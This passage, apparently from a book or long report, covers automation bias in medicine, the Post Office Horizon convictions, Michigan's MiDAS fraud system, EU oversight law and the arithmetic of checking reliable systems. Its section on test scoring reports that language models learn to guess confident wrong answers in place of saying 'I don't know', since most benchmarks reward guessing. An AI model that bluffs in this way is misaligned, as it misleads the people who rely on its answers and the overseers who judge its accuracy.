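Doctors first used such software on a very large scale in mammography. From the late 1990s, American radiologists had computer-aided detection programs, which mark suspicious spots on a breast X-ray. Fenton and colleagues (2007) compared clinics before and after they adopted the software, using records from 43 facilities and some 222,000 women. Specificity, the share of healthy women whom radiologists correctly cleared, fell from 90.2% to 87.2%, and biopsies rose by about a fifth. The cancer detection rate hardly changed. Lehman and colleagues (2015) found no overall benefit either, and radiologists who read some mammograms with the software and some without were more likely to miss a cancer when they used it. Neither study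 assigned the software at random.

Alberdi and colleagues (2004) tested what happens when the software fails. Twenty readers judged 60 sets of mammograms with the software's marks, and 19 others judged the same sets without them. Half the sets contained cancer, and the researchers deliberately included many cancers that the software had missed or marked in the wrong place. Readers with the software found fewer cancers than readers without it, and the gap was largest where the software had failed to mark the cancer. Readers apparently took the absence of a mark as a sign that there was no cancer.

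In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023), 27 radiologists graded 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion. They saw a suggested grade for each mammogram and thought an AI system had produced these suggestions, but the researchers had chosen them. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Graded correctly when the suggestion was right | Graded correctly when it was wrong |
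|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists, of whom there were only five, got more than half of the 12 wrongly labelled mammograms wrong. Nobody graded the mammograms without suggestions, so the difficulty of those 12 images could explain part of the gap in accuracy between them and the rest. The gap is probably too large for that to explain all of it.

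Teaching doctors about AI does not seem to be enough to prevent this. Qazi and colleagues (2025) ran a randomized trial in Pakistan with 44 physicians who had each completed 20 hours of training in AI literacy, including how to judge a model's output critically. All worked through six written cases and could consult advice from the language model GPT-4o. For half the physicians, the researchers inserted errors into the advice on three cases. This group scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, against 84.9% for those whose advice was sound. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about 7 to 21.

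The trial was small and appeared as a preprint, before peer review. Every physician had received the training, so the trial cannot show whether they would have done even worse without it. The result is more troubling because the physicians were free to ignore the advice. But, as in the flight simulations, the advice was wrong far more often than a nearly faultless oracle's would be.

### Losing the skill

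Bainbridge predicted that operators would lose their skills when a machine did the work. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) may have observed this in doctors who look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. Four Polish centres introduced AI that highlights possible growths on the screen during a colonoscopy, and doctors then used it in some examinations but not others. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before it was introduced with those done without it in the three months after.

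Before AI assistance was introduced, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients, or 28.4%. Afterwards, they found at least one in 145 of 648 unassisted examinations, or 22.4%. The 95% confidence interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. All 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies each, so inexperience does not explain the fall.

Three months is a surprisingly short time to lose a skill built up over thousands of examinations. The doctors may instead have lost a habit, scanning the screen less actively once they expected a box to appear around anything important. The study was also observational, and other things changed between the two periods. The centres performed 1,382 colonoscopies in the second period (including those with AI), 74% more than in the first, so the doctors may have been working faster. Even with AI, they found adenomas in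 only 25.3% of patients in the second period, a lower rate than without it in the first. The patients or working conditions may have been different, or the doctors' own searching may have deteriorated too much for the AI to make up for it. A randomized study in which some doctors never used the AI would help to separate these explanations.

### Trials in which AI helped

Patients may still be better off with the machines. Hassan and colleagues (2023) combined 21 randomized trials of AI-assisted colonoscopy involving 18,232 patients. Doctors found adenomas in 44.0% of patients with the AI and 35.9% without it. A hospital that can count on the system for every examination may reasonably accept some loss of unassisted skill in exchange for better detection, much as airlines did with the autopilot.

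Mammography has also improved since computer-aided detection. In a Swedish trial called MASAI, researchers randomly assigned more than 100,000 women to ordinary screening, in which two radiologists read every mammogram, or to screening with AI. The AI gave each mammogram a risk score. It sent most mammograms to one radiologist and the riskiest to two, and marked suspicious areas on those with high scores. Radiologists in the AI group found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 in the other group, and did 44% less reading.

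Some cancers found by screening would never have caused harm, so finding more is not always a benefit. Gommers and colleagues (2026) therefore counted the cancers diagnosed between screening rounds, which include those that screening had missed. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the other group. The difference could be due to chance, but the result makes it unlikely that the AI had made screening appreciably worse. Radiologists still read every mammogram, so the trial supports using AI to direct their attention but did not test letting the AI decide.

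In a trial in Taiwan, Lin and colleagues (2024) used AI to read the electrocardiograms of nearly 16,000 hospital patients. For a randomly chosen half, the system alerted the doctor when a patient appeared to be at high risk. Within 90 days, 3.6% of patients in the alert group had died, compared with 4.3% in the other group. The upper end of the confidence interval is close to no effect, so the size of the benefit is uncertain. Such alerts also change the patient's treatment, which makes the predictions harder to check later.

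Korom and colleagues (2025), from OpenAI and the clinic chain Penda Health, studied a language model across 39,849 patient visits in Nairobi. The model checked clinicians' notes during the visit and interrupted when it detected a possible mistake. Independent doctors found that clinicians who had the model made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. Patients did not report significantly better recoveries. Because the clinician forms a view first, this design is closer to QMR's critique of a doctor's diagnosis than to the Greek Oracle.

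In a few narrow tasks, AI already gives a diagnosis without a doctor. Wolf and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 164 young people with diabetes to either an eye examination by an autonomous AI system during an ordinary clinic visit or a referral to an eye specialist. Within six months, everyone in the first group had been examined, compared with 22% in the second. The benefit came from convenience and would have been much the same if the AI had been slightly less accurate than a specialist. The system's maker has accepted liability for its diagnoses, which settles a question that MYCIN's designers had left open.

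Language models can also do better alone than the doctors who consult them. Goh and colleagues (2024) gave 50 physicians written cases and let a randomly chosen half use GPT-4 in addition to their usual resources. The median score was 76% with the model and 74% without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone, with prompts written by the researchers, scored 92%.

The comparison makes the model look better than it is, because someone had already examined each patient and written down the relevant facts. In a study of 1,298 members of the public, Bean and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models helped people decide what might be wrong in a medical scenario. Given the full scenario, the models alone named a relevant condition about 95% of the time. People using the same models did so in fewer than 35% of cases, no better than people without them. Those using the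 models often left out important details, or received a good suggestion and did not act on it. Typing in plain English avoids the trouble INTERNIST-1's users had with its vocabulary, but people may still fail to mention what matters.

### Under-use and over-use in the same reader

The figures from Dratsch and colleagues suggest that the same doctor can trust a machine too much in some cases and too little in others. The inexperienced radiologists failed to correct about 80% of the wrong suggestions, but they also gave a wrong grade about 20% of the time when the suggestion was right. The next table applies these two rates to machines of different reliability.

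| Machine's reliability | Reader's errors per 1,000 after a right suggestion | Reader's errors per 1,000 after a wrong suggestion | Errors per 1,000 if the machine's grade simply stood |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 142 | 241 | 300 |
| 95% | 193 | 40 | 50 |
| 99% | 201 | 8 | 10 |

At 70% accuracy, roughly the rate in the main part of the experiment, most errors come from accepting bad advice. At 95%, rejecting good advice causes nearly five times as many errors as accepting bad advice. The calculation assumes that readers would treat a better machine the same way, which is doubtful because they might learn to follow it more often. It also counts every difference from the reference grade as an equally serious error, although a grade one step too high may lead to an extra scan and a grade too low may lead to a woman's death.

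Even so, experiments with planted errors, by design, mainly show the harm of over-use. If a hospital with a very accurate system responded to these experiments by telling its readers to be more sceptical, it might prevent a few of the 40 errors in the middle row but add to the 193.

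## When the law presumes that the computer is right

A radiologist who doubts a machine's suggestion can look at the mammogram again, but the subpostmasters who ran Britain's post offices could not check the Post Office's accounting system, Horizon, in the same way. When Horizon showed that money was missing, they could recount the cash, but only the Post Office and its supplier, Fujitsu, could investigate whether the figure was right. The law presumed that it was. Between 1999 and 2015, according to the Law Gazette, courts convicted more than 900 subpostmasters of theft, fraud and false accounting on evidence from Horizon.

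### How Horizon produced shortfalls

A subpostmaster is a self-employed person who runs a post office branch under contract. Branch staff entered every sale, deposit and pension payment into Horizon, which calculated how much cash and stock the branch should hold. At the end of each accounting period, the subpostmaster counted the cash and stock. If the count was lower than Horizon's figure, the Post Office usually demanded that the subpostmaster pay the shortfall.

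A shortfall could result from theft, from an honest mistake such as giving too much change, or from a wrong figure in Horizon. In October 2015, a user in Dalmellington, Scotland, was recording the arrival of £8,000 in cash when the screen stuck. She pressed the key again, and Horizon recorded the delivery four times. The accounts then showed £32,000 where there was only £8,000, a shortfall of £24,000. Fujitsu later found 112 such duplicates at 88 branches, going back to 2010. Its staff could also alter a branch's accounts remotely without the subpostmaster knowing, which the Post Office denied for years.

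Many subpostmasters who rang the helpline remember being told that nobody else had such problems. Each knew only about their own branch, so they could not see a pattern. To open the next day, they had to pay the shortfall or sign accounts stating that the cash was there. Signing was itself the crime of false accounting. Jo Hamilton, who ran a village branch in Hampshire, was charged with stealing about £36,000. The Post Office dropped the theft charge when she pleaded guilty to false accounting, so no court had to decide whether Horizon's figures were right.

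### From proof to presumption

Before 2000, a prosecutor who wanted to use a computer record had to show that the computer deserved some trust. The Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) sets out the old rule, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984. A computer-produced document could not prove a fact unless the party relying on it showed two things:

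1. There were no reasonable grounds for believing that improper use of the computer had made the statement inaccurate.
2. The computer had been operating properly at all material times, or any fault had not affected the document or its accuracy.

In 1997 the Law Commission, the official body that recommends changes to the law, advised Parliament to repeal section 69 without replacing it. According to the Law Gazette, it concluded that the section "serves no useful purpose". Marshall (2020), in *English law's evidential presumption that computer systems are reliable*, explains that people increasingly saw such formalities as cumbersome and hard to comply with. Parliament passed the repeal in 1999, and it took effect in 2000, while the Post Office was installing Horizon across the country.

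An older common law rule then filled the gap. Courts presume that a mechanical instrument was in order at the relevant time unless there is evidence to the contrary. IALS's *Recommendations for the probity of computer evidence* (2020) notes that the Law Commission took "mechanical instruments" to include computers. The presumption is reasonable for a weighing scale, because a bent scale will usually give wrong weights all day and anyone can test it with a known weight. But a program may handle a million transactions correctly and go wrong only when a user presses a key twice while the screen is stuck. Testing it the next morning with an ordinary transaction would not reveal the fault.

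The presumption is rebuttable. According to the Ministry of Justice, if someone shows that the software may not have been working correctly, the party relying on the record must prove that it was. In theory a defendant has little to prove, but the evidence of faults was in Fujitsu's error logs and the Post Office's files. Counsel's *The presumption that computers are reliable* argues that the accused could not give the court evidence to rebut the presumption.

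Seema Misra's trial in 2010 shows how hard it was to challenge the computer's evidence. The Post Office accused her of stealing about £74,000 from her branch in Surrey. She blamed Horizon, and her lawyers repeatedly asked for more of its data. Shortly before the trial, Post Office and Fujitsu staff had discussed a bug that could make a branch's accounts disagree with the central records, but nobody told the defence. The bug is the first entry in the High Court's *Summary of Bugs, Errors, Defects* (2019). The jury convicted Misra, and the judge sent her to prison while she was pregnant.

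It is unclear how often anyone cited the presumption in these trials, but it could influence a case even if nobody mentioned it. Prosecutors who did not expect to have to prove that Horizon worked had less reason to look for its faults, and defendants who could not prove that it had failed had a strong reason to plead guilty.

Section 69 might not have protected the subpostmasters either. In a shoplifting case in 1993, the House of Lords held that a store detective could satisfy it by testifying that the tills had been working, without any expert knowledge of computers. A Post Office employee could probably have given similar testimony about Horizon. But section 69 at least required the prosecution to produce a witness, whom the defence could question.

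### How the convictions came undone

The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) compares the 900 or more convictions with 90 in the previous 11 years, a roughly sevenfold rise in the yearly average. Most of those 90 came after Horizon was first used in 1996. The Post Office could reply that a better accounting system was catching thefts that paper accounts had missed. This was a reasonable hypothesis, and investigators could have tested it by tracing the missing money, but they often made little effort to do so.

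The Post Office treated the convictions, some of which led to prison sentences, as evidence that Horizon was reliable. It told critics that the courts had upheld the system, although the courts had relied on the system's own figures. Roxanne made the same mistake when she used her petrol gauge to confirm its own accuracy.

Alan Bates led 555 people, mostly subpostmasters, in a civil case against the Post Office, in which Horizon was finally examined thoroughly. In the High Court's *Bates & others -v- Post Office* (2019), Mr Justice Fraser decided a long list of questions about how the system worked. Henderson Chambers' *High Court critical of approach to evidence in Post Office litigation* (2020) summarises his findings by period. Horizon was "not remotely robust" from 2000 to 2010, "slightly more robust" from 2010 to 2015, and "more robust" from 2017. He also found that its faults had caused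 false shortfalls many times.

The Post Office's own side thought it had "lost on virtually every point", according to *Note on Potential Appeal of Horizon Judgment* (2019), which the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry published. The one consolation was a finding that the current version of Horizon was "relatively robust". That finding did not support the prosecutions, because they depended on earlier versions.

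In April 2021 the Court of Appeal quashed the convictions of Hamilton, Misra and 37 others. It found that the Post Office had treated shortfalls in Horizon, an unreliable system, as proven losses, and had acted as if the accused had to prove that there was no loss. The court upheld three other convictions because Horizon's figures had not been essential to those cases and the other evidence was strong enough without them.

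Going through hundreds of convictions this way would have taken years, and many people distrusted the courts too much to appeal. By early 2024 the courts had overturned only about a hundred. Parliament then passed the Post Office (Horizon System) Offences Act, which quashed most of the remaining convictions in England, Wales and Northern Ireland on 24 May 2024. Scotland passed its own law. Ministers accepted that the Act might clear some people who had in fact stolen money. There was no longer an acceptable way to tell them apart from the innocent, partly because so many of the original investigations had gone no further than Horizon's figure.

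A public inquiry under Sir Wyn Williams, a retired judge, published the first volume of its report in July 2025. It put the number of people prosecuted and convicted at around 1,000, and found that at least 13 people may have killed themselves because of what happened. *Post Office bosses ‘maintained fiction’ Horizon was accurate, inquiry concludes* (Payne, 2025) reports Williams's conclusion that senior people should have realised the system had faults, but instead "maintained the fiction that its data was always accurate". The volume makes 19 recommendations, all about compensation. Claimants had received about £1.73 billion by the end of September 2026, according to *New action on redress for postmasters affected by Post Office scandals* (Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade).

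The inquiry has not yet published its full account of how this happened. In July, Williams (2026) said in *Progress Update from Sir Wyn Williams* that the other five volumes would appear together and were still some months from completion. The police investigation is slower. According to Computer Weekly's *Sir Alan Bates questions UK government commitment to Post Office criminal investigation*, the police aim to send files to prosecutors in early 2028 but will miss that target by up to five years unless they get more staff.

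### Right most of the time, wrong about this account

Bev Littlewood, whose work with Strigini showed how little a clean record proves about rare faults, is one of the presumption's main critics. Ladkin, Littlewood and colleagues (2020), in *The Law Commission presumption concerning the dependability of computer evidence*, argue that neither section 69 nor the presumption reflects how software behaves. Under both, a computer is either "operating properly" or it isn't. But large programs contain faults that only certain inputs trigger, so a computer can work correctly for nearly everyone and still get one customer's transaction wrong. Showing that it usually works therefore does little to establish that it handled the disputed transaction correctly.

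The Post Office had relied on the opposite argument in the High Court. It argued that because Horizon processed enormous numbers of transactions and only a few known bugs affected branch accounts, a bug was very unlikely to explain any particular shortfall. The premises could be true without supporting the conclusion, as some invented figures show.

Suppose Horizon creates a large false shortfall in one in every 10,000 monthly accounts. It is then right for 99.99% of accounts. The table shows the results for different rates of theft, leaving out honest mistakes by staff.

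| How often someone really steals a large sum | Real thefts per million accounts | False shortfalls per million accounts | Share of shortfalls that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 account in 1,000 | 1,000 | 100 | 9% |
| 1 account in 10,000 | 100 | 100 | 50% |
| 1 account in 100,000 | 10 | 100 | 91% |

The system is equally reliable in every row, but the chance that a defendant is innocent depends on how often the computer creates a false shortfall compared with how often subpostmasters steal. If few of them steal, most of the accused will be innocent even though the computer is hardly ever wrong. Even in the first row, one accused person in 11 is innocent, which is far too many for a criminal court that relies on the shortfall alone. The Post Office's argument compares false shortfalls with the vast number of correct accounts, which don't lead to prosecutions.

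The same reasoning applies to any very reliable oracle whose answers can lead to an accusation. A court hears only about the answers that somebody acted on, and mistakes may be much more common among these than among the rest.

*The legal rule that computers are presumed to be operating correctly*, a later briefing note by Bohm, Christie and colleagues including Ladkin and Littlewood, concludes that the presumption "is proved to be wrong". That may be too strong. A rebuttable presumption allows for exceptions, and most computer records can be accurate even if one system is very bad. But Horizon did disprove the assumption that defendants could identify the exceptions.

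### Why courts presume anything at all

The presumption saves a great deal of work. A single burglary trial may include phone records, card payments, an entry log from an office door and the time stamp on a till receipt. If the prosecution had to prove that each of these computers was working, it would need several engineers to establish facts that nobody disputes. A guilty driver might escape conviction because the only person who understood the roadside equipment was unavailable. The Law Society of Ireland's *PO scandal sparks review of computer rules* reports the ministry's concern that requiring such proof could slow cases down, and the ministry mentions driving offences, which courts handle in very large numbers.

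Defendants benefit from the presumption too. Someone whose alibi depends on a record from a railway ticket gate cannot prove that the gate's software was working. Section 69 applied to both sides, so it could have kept that record out of court.

These are good reasons to accept a record that nobody has challenged, but they are much weaker once a defendant has denied its accuracy and asked to see the fault logs. Checking is then needed in one case instead of millions, and the organisation that owns the system can usually do it far more easily than the defendant can. In 2020, experts including Ladkin and Littlewood recommended to the Ministry of Justice that a party relying on a disputed record should first disclose the system's known errors, changes and audits. If these revealed problems or were missing, that party would have to show that the record was still reliable. It would not have to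 prove that the software was perfect, which would be impossible for a system of Horizon's size.

Disclosure still depends on the owner's honesty. The Post Office already had a duty to give defendants material that might help them, and repeatedly failed to. A new rule might have made its lawyers ask Fujitsu the right questions, but it could not have guaranteed truthful answers.

### Reform so far

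In January 2025 the Ministry of Justice asked for evidence on whether the presumption was still appropriate. It wants any change to cover evidence that software generates, such as Horizon's accounts or the output of fraud detection programs and AI, but not material that a device merely records, such as text messages and photographs. A breathalyser calculates its result, but the ministry still groups its readouts with recorded material, probably to keep drink-driving cases quick.

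In its response, Probable Futures, an academic project on the use of AI in law enforcement, proposed different boundaries, with separate levels of scrutiny for complex probabilistic systems, semi-automated technologies and regulated devices that follow fixed rules. This gives a better reason for scrutinising breathalysers less, since a regulator has tested them before police use them. The project also wants the prosecution to bear the burden of proof.

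In February 2026, Baroness Chakrabarti proposed bringing back section 69 in a House of Lords debate. She argued that the presumption had in effect reversed the criminal burden of proof in some cases (Parallel Parliament, *Victims and Courts Bill Debate*, 2026). If Ladkin and colleagues are right, her proposal would have replaced one unrealistic rule with another. Her revised proposal in March was better. It would have let a court admit computer evidence if nobody challenged it, if nobody reasonably could, or if the court was reasonably satisfied that it was reliable, so routine records would still have been admitted.

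She withdrew both proposals. Lord Arbuthnot, who had campaigned for the subpostmasters for years, told the House that the minister seemed determined to deal with the problem through the Criminal Procedure Rules, which govern how courts run cases. According to Parallel Parliament, he also read out the minister's summary of foreign practice. France requires proof that digital evidence is reliable and unaltered, Germany requires systems to pass formal tests, and India has a strict statutory process for authentication. Courts in all three countries still function, so stricter rules are workable, though the comparison does not show how much of a burden they impose.

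So the presumption survived the debate, and Arbuthnot called it an absurdity. Baroness Kidron asked how anyone could challenge a record under any new procedure without proper access to the system that produced it. According to Parallel Parliament, Lord Beamish pointed out that the Post Office was still defending old convictions that depended on Capture, an earlier accounting program that branches ran from floppy disks. The government had already agreed to compensate Capture's users.

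### Michigan's fraud detector

From October 2013 to August 2015, Michigan's unemployment agency used a system called MiDAS to look for people who had claimed benefits dishonestly. MiDAS compared claims with employers' records, and in many cases it decided without any human involvement that the claimant had committed fraud.

One method MiDAS used was to spread a worker's earnings evenly over a three-month period. Suppose someone earned $6,500 in the first five weeks, then lost the job and claimed benefits for the remaining eight. MiDAS would attribute $500 to each of the 13 weeks, so the person appeared to have hidden $500 a week while on benefits. The system then sent a questionnaire, often to an online account the person no longer used. If the person did not reply within about ten days, the system could record a finding of fraud. The agency demanded the money back with a penalty of up to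 four times the amount, and could take it from wages and tax refunds.

The agency's own review, completed in 2017, found that MiDAS had been wrong in 85% of the 40,195 cases it had decided alone. In another 22,589 cases, where an employee took some part, 44% of the fraud findings were wrong, leaving nearly 10,000 people wrongly accused. Human involvement may have reduced the error rate, although employees may also have received different kinds of cases.

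Horizon handled most transactions correctly, while MiDAS was wrong about most of the people it accused. Yet the organisations using them both acted on the output first and left the accused to disprove it, so neither had to find out how reliable its system was. In Michigan, even random decisions would have gone unnoticed for a while if enough people had failed to answer the questionnaire.

### Automation bias in European law

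Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires the makers of "high-risk" AI systems, which include many used in policing, courts and public benefits, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on the output, which the article calls "automation bias". For most systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

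The Act is unusual among laws in naming a finding from experimental psychology, but making overseers aware of that finding is a weak remedy, judging by the doctors in Pakistan who followed faulty advice despite their training in AI literacy. The power to reverse an output also helps only if the overseer has independent evidence. A Post Office official who had authority to overrule Horizon but could see only Horizon's figures would have had little basis for doing so. Horizon would probably fall outside the Act, because the Act's definition of AI excludes software that only follows rules written by people.

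Article 14 was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law postponed it a week before that date, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The article will now apply from 2 December 2027 to sensitive uses listed in the Act, such as policing and public benefits, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices.

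## How to match trust to reliability

European law now warns overseers that people tend to trust machines too much, but it does not specify how much trust is appropriate. A tax office with a very accurate oracle can waste money by checking every answer or do harm by checking none.

### What well-matched trust looks like

Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, distinguish trust, an attitude, from reliance, a behavior. A pilot may trust the autopilot but not rely on it because there is no time to switch it on. Lee and See use three terms to describe how well a person's trust matches a machine's capabilities.

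Calibration is the match between a person's trust in a machine and what the machine can do. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty trusted an automated navigation system too much and did not intervene when it malfunctioned. The ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. Some paper mill operators made the opposite mistake and rejected automatic controllers that could have helped them.

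Resolution is how finely trust distinguishes between levels of ability. Suppose someone feels "quite sure" of an oracle that is wrong once in 100 answers and "very sure" of one that is wrong once in 10,000. Their trust has hardly changed, although the second oracle makes a hundredth as many mistakes. Poor resolution is probably the most common problem with people's trust in very accurate machines, because 99% and 99.99% both seem high.

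Specificity is how finely a person adjusts their trust to a system's different functions and to changes over time. A tax adviser might trust an oracle on income tax but not on foreign inheritances, and trust it less in the week after a new budget.

Lee and See also say that trust can rest on how a machine has performed, how it works, and what its designers built it for. Trust that rests on only one of these tends to be fragile. People who know an opaque oracle only by its record may therefore go from trusting it too much to trusting it too little after one well-publicised mistake.

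A general readiness to trust machines may not be the main problem. In one experiment that Lee and See cite, people who scored high on a questionnaire about complacency caught 53.4% of a machine's failures, compared with 18.7% for those who scored low.

### When a check is worth its cost

Let *p* be the chance that an answer is wrong, *L* the loss if somebody acts on a wrong answer, *d* the chance that a check catches the error, and *c* the cost of the check. Without a check, the expected loss is *p* × *L*. With one, an error gets through only if the check misses it, so the expected loss falls by *p* × *L* × *d*. The check is worth making if

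*p* × *L* × *d* > *c*.

Suppose one answer in 1,000 is wrong, each wrong answer costs £10,000, and a check catches half of the errors. Checking an answer is then worth 0.001 × £10,000 × 0.5, or £5, so a clerk who costs £30 an hour should spend no more than ten minutes on each check.

Now suppose the office gives 10,000 answers a year. A mistake costs £1,000 in 9,900 of these cases and £1 million in the other 100. Each check costs £5, and checking catches half of the errors.

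| How often the oracle is wrong | Value of checking a small case | Value of checking a large case | What to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 50 | £10 | £10,000 | Every answer |
| 1 in 1,000 | 50p | £500 | Large cases only |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | Less than 1p | 50p | Nothing, apart from random audits |

In the middle row, checking everything would cost £50,000 a year and prevent losses of about £55,000 on average. Checking only the large cases would cost £500 and prevent £50,000 of those losses. As the oracle improves, it makes sense to stop checking everything and check only the cases in which a mistake would be very expensive.

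The rule leaves out the harm a checker can do by overturning right answers. In the £5 check, if changing a right answer costs as much as any other mistake, a clerk who changes more than about one right answer in 2,000 does more harm than good, even if the clerk works for free. Few people are that careful, so a checker who disagrees with a very good oracle should usually look more closely before changing the answer.

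The result of the rule also depends on whose losses are counted. The Post Office would have had to pay to investigate the shortfalls Horizon reported, while subpostmasters bore most of the loss when the figures were wrong. An organisation in that position will check too little if it considers only its own costs.

### How many audits it takes

The rule requires an estimate of *p*, and an office that stops checking answers can no longer update that estimate. It can keep doing so by auditing a few answers at random. The main purpose of an audit is to find out how often the oracle is wrong, so it can be worthwhile even when checking that particular answer would not be worthwhile on its own.

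If each audit has a chance *p* × *d* of exposing an error, then *n* audits will all miss with probability (1 − *pd*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the rule of three in another form:

*n* ≈ 3 / (*p* × *d*)

| Error rate | Audits needed for a 95% chance of finding an error, if each audit catches every error | The same, if each audit catches half |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 60 | 120 |
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 600 |
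| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 6,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 60,000 |

Audits thus take a long time to confirm that an oracle is excellent, but they can show fairly quickly that it has become bad. Suppose an oracle answers 1,000 questions a day, and the office audits ten of the answers and catches half of the errors in them. If the error rate is 1 in 1,000, the office may need 600 days to find one. If an update raises the rate to 1 in 20, it will probably find an error within 12 days.

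By then, though, the oracle will have given about 600 wrong answers. It would be better to audit 120 answers on the first day after every update, which costs £600 at £5 each, and then return to ten a day. It is safest to sample answers the oracle has already given in ordinary use.

### Scoring a system's confidence

Checking is much cheaper if the system can indicate which answers are doubtful. Suppose an oracle is wrong once in 1,000 answers and marks ten in every 1,000 as doubtful. If the marked answers include nine-tenths of its errors, the office can check those ten for £50 and reach most of the errors, instead of paying £5,000 to check all 1,000.

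This works only if the confidence is calibrated. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai et al., 2025) explains calibration with Philip Dawid's example of a weather forecaster. A weak requirement is that the average forecast matches the overall share of rainy days. Dawid's stricter requirement is that it rains on 30% of the days with a 30% forecast, on 80% of the days with an 80% forecast, and so on.

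To score a system, testers group its answers by stated confidence and compare each group's confidence with its accuracy. Here is an invented example with 1,000 answers.

| Stated confidence | Answers | Correct | Actual accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 800 | 784 | 98% | 1 point |
| 90% | 150 | 120 | 80% | 10 points |
| 60% | 50 | 35 | 70% | 10 points |

The expected calibration error is the average of the gaps, weighted by the number of answers, which is 0.8 × 1 + 0.15 × 10 + 0.05 × 10 = 2.8 points.

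That measure can be misleading for a nearly faultless oracle. In the top row, the gap is only one point, but the system makes twice as many errors as its stated confidence implies, so a check is worth twice as much. If answers marked 99.99% are right 99.9% of the time, the gap is less than a tenth of a point, but errors are ten times as frequent as stated. Supporting a claim of 99.99% would take about 30,000 correct answers in a row, all from the group marked 99.99%.

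Calibration is also not enough by itself. Where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who gives a 30% chance every day is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone choose a day for a picnic. The Brier score measures both calibration and how well the forecasts separate wet days from dry ones. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, so lower scores are better. A system that is right 70% of the time will average 0.21 if it states 70% confidence and 0.25 if it states 90%, so overstating its confidence worsens its score.

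### Why most tests reward guessing

Most tests of language models don't account for confidence. They give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess never scores lower than "I don't know" and sometimes scores higher. Kalai and colleagues examined ten widely used tests and found that nine scored answers this way. The tenth used a graded scale, but might still have rated "I don't know" below a passable answer containing invented facts.

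OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, an article about the paper, reports that a widely used chatbot gave three different dates for Adam Kalai's birthday, all wrong. On a test that gives points only for correct answers, a random date has a 1 in 365 chance of earning a point, and "I don't know" earns nothing.

Kalai and colleagues suggest giving each test a stated confidence threshold *t* and taking off *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. If the chance of being right is *q*, the expected score for answering is

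*q* − (1 − *q*) × *t*/(1 − *t*),

which is above zero only when *q* is above *t*. For a threshold of 90%, a mistake costs nine points.

Suppose two models each know the answers to 80 questions out of 100. One guesses the other 20 and gets five right, while the other leaves them blank. The usual scoring gives the guesser 85 points and the cautious model 80. With the nine-point penalty for each wrong answer, the guesser's 15 mistakes lower its score to −50, while the cautious model still has 80. A buyer looking for an oracle would want the ranking that includes the penalty, but most published rankings use the usual scoring.

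Training also affects calibration. Kalai and colleagues reproduce OpenAI charts showing that GPT-4's confidence on multiple-choice questions was well calibrated after its initial training on text, but less so after the later training that made it a better assistant.

### Whether people can use confidence scores

Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026) gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles in *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, a study presented at the AAAI conference. For each puzzle, participants chose one of five answers alone, then saw a suggestion labelled with high, medium or low confidence and could change their answer. They believed the suggestions came from an AI, but the researchers had scripted them, and half were wrong.

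The confidence label was helpful on eight puzzles, where it showed high confidence in a right suggestion or low confidence in a wrong one. Seeing the suggestion raised accuracy by 20 percentage points on these puzzles, but by only two points on the seven where the label was misleading. The label showed medium confidence on the other five.

The misleading labels led people to give up right answers for wrong suggestions labelled high-confidence, and to keep wrong answers when a right suggestion was labelled low-confidence. The researchers' index of people's tendency to reject right advice was 6.29 with the misleading labels and 0.54 with the helpful ones.

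Helpful labels unsurprisingly worked better than misleading ones, so the size of the difference is the more interesting result. But the experiment did not compare a calibrated system with a miscalibrated one. Everyone saw both kinds of label in one session, on different puzzles in a fixed order, so differences between the puzzles may explain part of the gap. A calibrated system that states 90% confidence is still wrong one time in ten, and Fregosi and colleagues would count those errors as miscalibrated.

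Participants also rated each suggestion's usefulness from 1 to 4. High-confidence suggestions averaged 2.48 and low-confidence ones 1.87, but suggestions with helpful labels averaged only 2.21, compared with 2.09 for those with misleading labels. If customers react the same way, a company will gain more from making its oracle sound confident than from making its confidence accurate.

### When people give the machine too little weight

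In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026) tested a system whose confidence was calibrated. They asked 1,501 people to judge whether statements based on Wikipedia were true. Participants saw GPT-4o's estimate of how likely each statement was to be true, which the researchers had adjusted to match how often such statements were true. Participants could also search the web, and they earned 35 cents for each correct judgement.

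People were right 73.5% of the time. Copying the AI, as preemption would recommend if the AI was the better judge, would have made them right 73.3% of the time. People improved on the AI when it was unsure, scoring 62% on statements it gave a 50% chance of being true, but they did worse than if they had copied it when it gave a probability below 33% or above 69%.

Agarwal and colleagues' statistical model suggests that participants gave the AI's estimate about the right weight but were overconfident in what they had found or thought themselves. This differs from the usual explanation, that people distrust machines. Of the statements participants called definitely true, 16% were false. They also made less effort when the AI's rating was certain, spending about 40% less time on statements it rated certainly true than on those it rated at 50%.

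In a second stage, the researchers compared several ways of dividing the work.

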